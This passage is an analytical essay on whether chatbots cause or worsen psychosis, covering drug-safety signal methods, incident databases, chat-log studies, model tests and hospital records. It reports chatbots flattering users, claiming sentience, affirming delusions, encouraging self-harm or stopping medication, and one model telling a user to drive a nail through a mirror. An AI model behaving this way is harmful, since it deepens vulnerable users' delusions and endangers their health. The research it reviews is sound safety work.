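A harm reaches the database only if somebody suspects the product and takes the trouble to report it. Robert Sullivan, an anaesthesiologist in Maryland, fell ill with pulmonary hypertension three weeks after a covid vaccination. He told The BMJ that when he tried to file a report with the US vaccine reporting system, the form was cumbersome and timed out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

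With chatbots, a doctor first has to find out that the patient uses one. Østergaard's team searched psychiatric records for harmful chatbot use, but doctors in that hospital system don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the team could find only cases in which a patient had happened to mention one. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that Østergaard called these cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many more patients use chatbots in ways that worry their doctors. But the records couldn't show that chatbots had caused the symptoms, and more records of the same kind couldn't either.

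A major reason to use a ratio instead of a count is that under-reporting distorts it less. If doctors reported only one in ten reactions, evenly across drugs and harms, every count would be ten times too low but the ratios would stay the same.

Uneven reporting is more of a problem. Stimulated reporting happens when publicity, a lawsuit or a campaign prompts people to report a harm they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If news coverage doubled the reports of the harm in the example from 20 to 40, the ratio would rise from 4 to nearly 8 even if no more patients fell ill. The European Medicines Agency's addendum lists duplicate reports, rapid growth in use and publicity about unfounded concerns among the reasons that reports can surge with no new danger. Following the ratio over time instead of the raw count helps when the publicity is about the product in general, but not much when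 the coverage is all about the same harm.

That is the situation with AI psychosis. After the summer of 2025, any psychiatrist who read a newspaper had a reason to ask newly psychotic patients about ChatGPT, so more cases would have come to light even if no more had occurred. They could still be genuine, since publicity also brings in real cases that doctors would have missed. One partial check is to sort cases by when the symptoms began. If doctors who started asking in late 2025 found as many patients who had fallen ill a year earlier as patients who had fallen ill that spring, then attention probably explains most of the surge. (Memories fade and patients move away, so the older cases would be somewhat undercounted.)

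### What the FDA does with its signals

The FDA publishes a list of potential safety signals for drugs every quarter, usually before it knows whether a drug is responsible. For example, when it updated its April to June 2022 list in February 2023, it was still evaluating a possible drug interaction involving everolimus and sirolimus. Publishing the list lets the FDA tell people about an investigation without advising them to do anything.

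Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed up 603 potential signals that the FDA had published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 (78%) of those had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label (319 cases). Only 59 of the resolved signals, or one in seven, led to a safety announcement or other message to the public.

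They then looked for outside evidence on the signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published research on 57 of the resolved signals, but at least one study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of these (30%). The agency's Sentinel system searches insurance claims and health records for harms. It had published relevant assessments for four of the signals, and none supported the agency's action.

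The 78% measures only how often the FDA acted, so it isn't the share of signals that were real. It would also be wrong to conclude that 70% of the actions were false alarms. About 70% of the publications the researchers found were case reports or case series, which can seldom show whether a signal is real, and Loke and colleagues also had trouble finding proper studies of suspected reactions. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the FDA either relies on evidence it doesn't publish or needs to evaluate its signals more thoroughly.

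The FDA doesn't wait for published proof before it adds a line to a drug's label. This seems proportionate, since the drug stays on sale and doctors and patients still decide whether to use it. The agency is much more sparing with public announcements.

### How many cases would occur anyway

Chatbots have no equivalent of the FDA's database, so nobody can calculate a reporting ratio for them. Another method needs no reports about other products. It compares the number of cases observed among users with the number one would expect from the background rate:

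expected cases = number of users × background rate × length of the period

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) provides the best available background rate. It pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, with a confidence interval from 22.0 to 31.7. At that rate, 100 million chatbot users would have about 27,000 new cases a year, or roughly 500 a week, even if chatbots caused none of them.

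Rates also vary widely around the average. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* used comparable methods in 17 areas of six countries and counted 2,774 people with a first episode. The rate ranged from 6 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 46 in Paris (Healio, 2017). Among 100 million users, the expected number of first episodes could therefore be anywhere from 6,000 to 46,000, depending on where they lived. People use chatbots all over the world, but most of the studies behind the pooled figure come from Europe.

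With so much uncertainty, a count of cases among all users could only reveal a very large effect. Suppose chatbots cause 266 extra cases a year, all among the 1% of users who chat for hours a day. Across all 100 million users, that is an increase of 1%, which nobody would notice. The same harm would be much easier to see in a comparison limited to the heavy users.

| Who and when | Expected by coincidence | With 266 extra cases | Increase |
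|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million users, one year | 26,600 | 26,866 | 1% |
| 1 million heavy users, one year | 266 | 532 | Twofold |
| 1 million heavy users, first month of heavy use | 22 | 288 | Thirteenfold |

The last row assumes that all the extra cases begin within a month after heavy chatbot use starts. Short windows like this are standard in vaccine safety studies, where they work well because people rarely time their vaccination in response to an illness they don't yet know they have.

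Heavy chatbot use is different because oncoming psychosis may drive the use. If it does, cases will cluster in the first month of heavy use even if the chatbot is harmless, so an investigator would have to exclude anyone whose symptoms began before the heavy use.

Heavy users may also be at higher risk to begin with. The European study found the highest rates in men aged 18 to 24, and some people probably turn to chatbots because they are isolated or already unwell. If heavy users' background rate were three times the average, we would expect about 800 cases a year among them. The 532 cases in the table, which looked like a doubling, would then be fewer than expected. So the right comparison is with people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history who don't use chatbots heavily.

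The comparison also requires both numbers to measure the same thing. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. At the background rate, only about 4,000 out of 800 million people would develop a new psychotic disorder each week. But the 560,000 includes people with mania and people who have been ill for years, who may be counted again every week, and possible signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis. A fair comparison would need the share of similar non-users who show such signs in a given week, and nobody has measured that in the same way.

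### Counting AI incidents

AI psychosis almost certainly met the European Medicines Agency's definition of a signal by the autumn of 2025, since clinicians in Britain and the United States had independently described similar patients. But no agency was responsible for declaring it a signal, and the available records would have been a poor basis for screening.

Those records are mostly news stories. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that uses machine learning to find incidents in the press. Both help show what kinds of harm occur, but what they include depends on what journalists consider a good story, and neither includes the number of people who used the product without trouble.

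Even counting the reports is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots had responded badly to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, they counted two instances for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each summarised a whole class of harm, including one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD monitor, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed summaries and duplicates, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The recorded increase therefore ranges from threefold to at least five-thousandfold, depending on the database and what counts as a case.

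Disproportionality doesn't work well for AI reports either, because it needs a sensible comparison set. A drug database contains thousands of other medicines, most of which could cause the same harm. The other entries in an AI database are about things like car crashes and faked videos. Delusions would make up a far larger share of the chatbot reports than of the rest, but only because people use chatbots for long conversations and don't use the other systems that way. Comparing one chatbot with another would make more sense, but ChatGPT has most of the users and gets most of the press, which could skew the comparison.

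AI psychosis also lacks an agreed case definition. Au Yeung and colleagues complain that people use the label for mania without psychosis, for intense emotional dependence on a chatbot, and as internet slang for ordinary heavy use. They want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have experienced it to develop a working definition through a formal consensus process. Without a shared definition, two hospitals could count very different numbers of cases in the same set of patients.

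### Six phases, and a test on self-driving cars

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, accept that incident databases can't yield a precise risk and try to extract something coarser. During an epidemic, officials often have to act on incomplete case counts, so they ask whether the disease is emerging, spreading or settling down. The researchers propose six such phases for a type of AI harm:

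1. No evidenced occurrence. Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. Rare occurrence. Incidents are sporadic, and their rate is very low for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated. Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated. The rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated. Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
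6. Rare, mitigated. The controls work, though some risk remains.

The measures differ by phase, from simple monitoring early on to mandatory reporting and audits later. The researchers identify the phase with a model that corrects incident counts for reporting delays, divides them by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where we can check whether this works. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles driven each year. So Abraham and colleagues could compare the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with an official record that doesn't depend on the press.

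The database's monthly counts barely matched the state's. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and allowing for delays in the news hardly improved it. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month from each source, the sources agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The number of incidents was flat, but with mileage data included, the rate per mile seemed to be falling, though the fall was small enough to be chance.

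They conclude that a model can't determine the phase from such data and that a panel of experts should do it, with the model's output as one input. To illustrate this, they read the incident reports themselves and, drawing on what they knew of the industry, picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. The last two matched important shifts in the official record.

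This is a promising demonstration, but it isn't yet a test of expert panels. The researchers convened no panel, and the people who read the reports had also analysed the official record. The researchers acknowledge that the changes they found were in how many cars were on the road. We don't yet know whether experts can spot a change in how dangerous each car is, which is the more important question for chatbots.

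Their other case study, on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), shows how much the classification depends on judgement. According to the model, the risk moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there. Under the six-phase rules, the later period counts as endemic and mitigated. The researchers called it unmitigated anyway, because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They may well be right, but a government could respond quite differently to the two labels.

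The public may also mistake an expert's label for a measurement. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a story on deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale", with a headline that attributed the claim to a study. If a panel announced a "rapid expansion" of AI psychosis, the press could similarly present it as a research finding, and the coverage would then prompt more reports.

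### Reporting schemes for AI harms

Better data would reduce the need for such judgements. Bommasani and colleagues propose a government system for reporting adverse events from AI, with reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and extend it later, since overly broad criteria have sometimes produced too many irrelevant reports in other systems. Reports would go to whichever agency knows the subject. They cite NASA's confidential scheme for aviation as a way to encourage honest reporting, and suggest that developers who test thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from mandatory reporting. Someone would still have to read the reports, and a comparable US scheme for cyberattacks is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to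 be far larger.

Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme for mental health. They suggest that doctors ask which chatbot the patient used, for how long and at what hours, whether it made them lose sleep, whether it influenced important beliefs or decisions, and what happened when they stopped. If doctors recorded the answers in a standard form, reports about chatbots could be better than most reports about drugs. The FDA's database lacks the timing and duration of treatment, but doctors could get both to the minute from a chat log if the patient agreed to share it.

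The schemes in force as of May 2026 would not produce anything like this. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious. California's law applies to only a handful of developers and doesn't require public disclosure, and New York's will have the same limits.

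Even a good reporting scheme would supply only the number of reported harms, not the number of users needed to calculate a rate. The companies have data on usage but publish little of it. In a 2024 index of 14 developers that Bommasani and colleagues cite, the average score for openness about how people use the models was 15%. OpenAI could publish how many people use each version of ChatGPT for several hours a day, and how often conversations with each version show signs of psychosis, without releasing any messages. If the signs were much more common with GPT-4o than with GPT-5 among otherwise similar users, that would be better evidence than many more newspaper stories.

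## The evidence that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis

People who say that chatbots are linked to psychosis may mean that chatbots affirm delusions, make an existing psychosis worse, or cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Transcripts can show whether a chatbot affirmed a user's delusions, but not what would have happened to the user without the chatbot.

By late 2026, researchers had left little doubt that chatbots can affirm delusions. They had some evidence that chatbots worsen existing psychosis, but very little that chatbots cause it.

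### From a hypothesis to hospital records

| Date | What appeared | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Østergaard's first editorial | A hypothesis, with imagined cases |
| Summer 2025 | Press stories and psychiatrists' accounts | Anecdotal reports |
| September 2025 | A test of chatbots on simulated delusional users | Evidence about chatbots' replies |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania | A figure with a denominator |
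| November 2025 | A search of Danish psychiatric records | Cases that clinicians had noted |
| March 2026 | An analysis of 19 users' chat logs | Whole conversations |
| October 2026 | A search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center | Patients sorted by the chatbot's apparent role |

Østergaard's hypothesis concerned people who were already prone to psychosis. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) trace it to two features of chatbots: the conversations seem realistic, and the technology is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia. It counts in the hypothesis's favour that Østergaard published it before he had any cases, because he can't have fitted it to them. But some chatbot users would have developed psychosis anyway, so there would have been reports even if he was wrong. By July 2025, when he published a second editorial subtitled "From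 Guesswork to Emerging Cases", there were cases but still no comparison group.

Research followed slowly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, covered seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots rather than people.

The first published rate came from OpenAI, which estimated on 27 October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned in a footnote that a search for something so rare will produce false positives. Suppose that 200 out of a million users really show such signs, and that a detector catches 180 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag about 680 people, or roughly 0.07%, and about 500 of them would be false positives. The true number could also be higher if OpenAI's detector misses people who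 express their delusions vaguely.

Even an exact figure would not show whether ChatGPT had anything to do with these people's illness.

### Chatbots affirm delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what chatbots say to delusional users. It analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, such as "endorses a delusion". In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

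The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help only a little more than half the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about one case in ten.

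These percentages don't describe ordinary chatbot use. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they had no logs from healthy users for comparison. Their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has said, which chatbots do for all kinds of people. They also found that conversations lasted longer after a romantic message or a claim of sentience. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may be more likely to elicit them.

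Researchers compare chatbots by giving them all the same delusional material. An early example, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), used simulated users whose delusions grew from one message to the next. All the chatbots reinforced delusions to some degree, and did so more readily when the user only hinted at the delusion.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer conversation. One researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a simulation. The researchers then gave five models none, part or all of this conversation, followed by alarming messages such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply for risky behaviour from 0 to 3.

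| Model | Released | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 |

Four of these models came out within a month of each other, so their age can't explain the gap between them. With no earlier conversation, Grok confirmed that a user's reflection was a hostile being and told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. GPT-4o was fairly cautious at first, but its risk score rose from 0.77 without the earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it. Claude and GPT-5.2 intervened more as the conversation grew longer. The study collected only one reply per model for nearly every prompt, but the difference between the two groups is too large for that to matter much.

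A test on real conversations also found progress, though less of it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people's logs and had several models write the next reply. In the original logs, 86% of the chatbots' replies showed the delusional behaviours under test, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked these stretches for their bad replies. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate was only 50%, so the fairer estimate of the improvement is from 50% to 15.6%. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32%, so OpenAI's models got worse before they got better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64%, and one version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, judged the replies, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

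The two studies conflict on how long conversations affect safety. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation went on, whereas in *DelusionEval* an extra 100 messages of history made GPT-5.4 about four percentage points more likely to give a delusional reply. The studies used different models and different material. Lee's final messages were meant to alarm a clinician, and a good model should notice the problem after 116 turns of delusion. Real users mostly write less alarming things, and a model may go along with each of them. If so, a chatbot could pass a test of crises and still respond badly in the weeks before one. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated 30 days of worsening psychosis with 15 models and distinguished four patterns of response over time.

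*LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out another weakness in most such tests. They use the interface for software developers, while the public uses the ChatGPT app or website, where the same model may behave differently.

Still, the logs and the tests show that chatbots can affirm delusions, and that some do it much more than others. How often this happens in ordinary use is less clear. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and Nicholls and colleagues describe the rate of severe "reality distortion potential" in that study as comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%. Both figures depend on broad definitions and automated detection.

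### What clinicians wrote down

Neither logs nor tests can show what happened to the users' health. For that, two groups of researchers turned to hospital records.

According to PsyPost, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched more than ten million notes from the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, covering September 2022 to June 2025. Searching for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read every note independently and then settled their disagreements. Chatbot use seemed potentially harmful in 38 patients. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, where patients used chatbots to count calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to learn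 about their symptoms.

The Vanderbilt study began after clinicians noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News. Bergson and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and discarded incidental matches by hand. That left 73 of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care. Seventeen had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the remaining 28, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Bergson and colleagues call these cases AI psychosis.

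The researchers found 18 cases of amplified symptoms, three of new symptoms in a previously healthy person, six in which the chatbot had become the object of the delusion, and one that fitted no category.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable to chatbots early in the illness. The difference could also arise because doctors look harder for a cause when someone first becomes psychotic. If a patient has had schizophrenia for ten years, a doctor has less reason to blame ChatGPT for the latest episode.

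The study also reports that clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it appears, because more than half of the search period came after the release. About 16 cases would have fallen in that part even if they had been spread evenly. Chatbot use also grew enormously during the search period. Clinicians named ChatGPT in their notes in only 15 cases, and GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model in the last eight months of the search.

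Both searches must have missed many patients. If 10% of the Danish patients used ChatGPT, the same share as adults worldwide, there would be about 5,400 users, but chatbots appeared in the notes of only 126 patients, or one for every 43 estimated users. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots and may not have written down what they did hear. Other people with chatbot-related delusions never saw a psychiatrist.

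Multiplying the 38 cases by 43 would be wrong, though, because clinicians are more likely to write down use that worries them. Notes can also overstate harm when a clinician who has read about AI psychosis blames a chatbot for something that would have happened anyway. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful use, but greater use or greater attention could explain it.

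### Why 0.013% and 0.07% don't confirm each other

The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care there. Bergson and colleagues are wrong that this "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, because the two figures measure different things.

| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could be counted** | ChatGPT users | Patients in mental health care | Psychiatric patients |
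| **Period** | One week | 40 months | 33 months |
| **What counted** | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | Any apparent harm to mental health from chatbot use |
| **How researchers found it** | Automated detection in messages | Keywords in clinicians' notes | Keywords in clinicians' notes |
| **Result** | 0.07% | 0.013% | 0.07% |

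If the figures measured the same thing, psychiatric patients would be about one-fifth as likely as the average ChatGPT user to show signs of psychosis, which is hard to believe. The Vanderbilt percentage is also hard to interpret because only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, but the denominator includes everyone treated for depression or anxiety. If 5,000 of the patients had a psychotic disorder (a number chosen only for illustration), 0.56% of them would be cases of AI psychosis.

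Such figures can agree by accident, as the Danish result does with OpenAI's. Thirty-eight of nearly 54,000 patients is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's number, but only 11 of the 38 had delusions, or 0.02% of all the patients.

### Do chatbots make an existing psychosis worse?

Chatbots probably cause or worsen psychosis in at least some patients. Clinicians in Denmark and the United States have recorded cases in which they thought this happened, and there is a credible mechanism. Moore and Anthis's team point to psychological models of psychosis in which an odd belief is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it instead of testing it against reality.

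Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that three features of chatbots combine into an "amplification spiral": the chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces material tailored to the user's history and ideas, and agrees with the user. It also keeps discussing the subject after a friend would have tired of it. They say the hypothesis still needs testing. A chatbot can also do harm without reinforcing a delusion, by encouraging a patient to stop taking medication, as in two of the published case reports.

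Nobody has compared these patients with similar ones who didn't use chatbots, which is the weak point in the evidence. Bergson and colleagues classed 18 cases as amplified based on clinicians' written accounts, but those patients might have deteriorated anyway. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or exacerbate psychosis. This is correct if "establish" means prove, but harm can be probable without being proved. Nobody yet knows how large the effect is or how many patients it involves.

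A chatbot's effect on psychosis may also depend on the model. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models sometimes used the trust built over a long conversation to persuade the user to seek help. A patient who talks to such a model every night might get better care than one who talks to nobody.

### New psychosis in people who were well

The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would not otherwise have had it is much weaker. The most direct clinical support is the Vanderbilt study's three cases of new symptoms. The 17 first episodes are less relevant than they look, because someone having a first psychotic episode may already have had another mental illness. Only three of the 28 patients had no record of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 had taken some, though they may have started it for the episode itself.

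*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger collection of 185 accounts that people submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users and the rest from relatives, partners or friends. Raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. They suspected a first mental illness in 45% of all accounts.

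That last figure is very uncertain. The raters often disagreed about it, with an agreement score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so a rater could easily have assumed there were none when none was mentioned. Among users who wrote in about themselves, more than half already had a psychiatric diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection and say they are not evidence of causality.

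In the 86 accounts that date the start of the harm, the dates cluster between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its overly flattering update and let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations, so the timing fits the idea that a product change caused harm. But the support group opened its form in August 2025, when newspapers were running many such stories, and people tend to report recent experiences, so the same cluster could have appeared even if the product had not changed.

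These accounts are also not independent of the chat logs. The Human Line Project supplied some of the logs that Moore and Anthis's team analysed, and *DelusionEval* reused the same logs. Some of the same people may therefore appear in all three sources.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept everything in the transcripts and still doubt that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because people already at risk of psychosis may use chatbots more. In July 2025 Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 950 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early signs of psychosis. People with high scores were no more likely to have tried a chatbot. But among those who had, 22% of high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. High scorers were also more likely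 to turn to chatbots for emotional support and to regard one as a friend or therapist.

In that survey, 47% of people who used chatbots several times a day had high scores, compared with 26% of less frequent users. Frequent users may therefore have a higher background rate of psychosis, but because people were surveyed only once, the results could also mean that heavy use produced the symptoms.

A delusion about technology also doesn't show that the technology caused it. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. The Vanderbilt records include as many patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use as patients with AI psychosis. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, replies in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that a chatbot is different because it responds and reinforces the belief. This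 is a good reason to suspect that chatbots make delusions worse, but a weaker reason to think that they start them, since in most reported cases the odd idea comes from the user.

Sceptics also question whether these cases are psychosis. Nicholls and colleagues note that most involve delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of primary psychotic disorders. Some may be manic episodes in which the chatbot was incidental, and others may be people who were badly misled about how brilliant they were and recovered when someone corrected them. The unusual pattern could equally be a sign of something new. Au Yeung and colleagues describe cases that begin with innocuous everyday use and drift gradually into unusual beliefs, which one would not expect if the chatbot use were a coincidence. But psychosis often develops gradually, and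 people who describe a case afterwards already know the outcome, which may shape their account.

Finally, sceptics can point out that thousands of chatbot users would become psychotic each year even if chatbots had no effect. None of the studies measured whether more people are becoming psychotic than before. If chatbots were a major cause, psychiatric services should eventually see a rise in first episodes of psychosis.

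These arguments are persuasive against the claim that chatbots cause new psychosis. They are much weaker support for the idea that chatbots are safe for people who are already ill, because an illness that leads someone to use a chatbot can still get worse with use. They also explain why the existing evidence is weak, but they aren't evidence that chatbots have no effect.

### Studies that could settle it

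A randomised trial would be the most convincing test, but it would have to be huge. At the background rate of about 27 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a one-year trial would need roughly 90,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would also be unethical to assign anyone to a chatbot that its makers expected to reinforce delusions.

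AI companies could do something similar without that problem. When OpenAI has a model it believes is safer, it could give that model to a random selection of users first, then compare how often signs of psychosis appear in their messages and in other users' messages over the following months. This would show whether the choice of model matters, but not whether using a chatbot is worse than using none. Signs in messages are a poor substitute for diagnoses, so the company would need some users' permission to link their accounts to their medical records. It would also have to keep track of people who left because they found the new model cold.

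Small experiments, like those Østergaard has proposed, could test the steps by which a chatbot might cause or worsen psychosis. For example, researchers could randomly assign volunteers with mildly odd ideas to a chatbot that questions those ideas or one that stays neutral, then measure how firmly they hold them afterwards. A change in conviction over an hour would support the proposed mechanism, but it wouldn't show that a chatbot can cause a psychotic episode.

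A cohort study could observe psychosis itself. Researchers would recruit young people with early warning signs, who develop psychosis far more often than the general population, and follow them for several years. They would rate participants' symptoms regularly and have access to their chat logs. The case for a causal effect would be much stronger if heavy use usually came before the symptoms got worse, and still predicted psychosis after allowing for sleep, drugs and earlier symptoms. If the symptoms usually came first, the sceptics would probably be right. Bergson and colleagues and Morrin and colleagues both call for prospective studies, and Shah and Morrin want studies of whole populations. A high-risk cohort would provide little evidence about people with no warning signs, who are the ones at issue.

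A case-control study would be faster. Clinics would ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use in the months before the first symptom, and ask the same questions of people of the same age and sex without psychosis. Dated chat logs would matter because a patient who has come to blame ChatGPT will remember their use of it differently from someone who hasn't.

Changes to the product offer another way to test for causation. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default for almost everyone at once, whatever their mental state. If new episodes then fell among ChatGPT users but not among users of other chatbots, oncoming illness could not easily explain the difference. The effect would have to be large to be detectable, and researchers would need to know which chatbot each patient had used before falling ill, which hospitals don't yet record.

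Any of these studies would also have to run long enough to distinguish additional cases of psychosis from cases that chatbots only bring on earlier. A chatbot might bring on an episode at 22 that would otherwise have come at 25, and a one-year study would count it as an additional case. Preventing the earlier onset would still benefit the patient, who would have three more healthy years.

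## How likely harm must be before a warning is worth giving

A cohort study of chatbot users at high risk of psychosis would take several years. Until one is finished, experts can only estimate how likely the harm is, and they have to decide whether it is likely enough to justify a particular piece of advice. A short formula can help if they can also estimate how much harm the advice would prevent and what people would lose by following it.

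### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability that the harm is real, G the amount of harm a warning would prevent if the harm is real, and C everything people lose by following the warning. People lose C whether or not the harm is real. For example, those who follow a warning against late-night chats give them up either way.

On average, the warning prevents pG of harm. It does more good than harm when

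pG > C, which is the same as p > C/G.

A warning is worth giving when the probability of harm is greater than C/G, where C is the loss the warning would cause and G is the loss it would prevent if the harm is real. If G is ten times C, the warning is worth giving once the harm is more than 10% likely.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply this to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who spend an hour running up the hill lose $60 of work, and a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. As many as 90% of his cries could be false alarms, and the village would still lose less on average than if he had kept quiet. One false alarm therefore doesn't show that it was wrong to warn.

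Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test*. Their question was when a doctor should treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their answer as

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a warning that costs the same either way, B is G − C and H is C, and the expression simplifies to C/G. The medical version is more general because it also covers warnings that cost more when they turn out to be false.

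People can easily count the rarity of a harm twice. Here p is the probability that chatbots cause the harm at all, not the chance that a given user falls ill. G is smaller if few users would fall ill even if the harm is real. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots worsen psychosis, but enters 1% for p because psychosis is rare, has counted the rarity in both p and G. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar error in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the event they want to prevent, such as another blood clot, they can count the risk of a clot in both the probability and the benefit.

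### The same advice for two audiences

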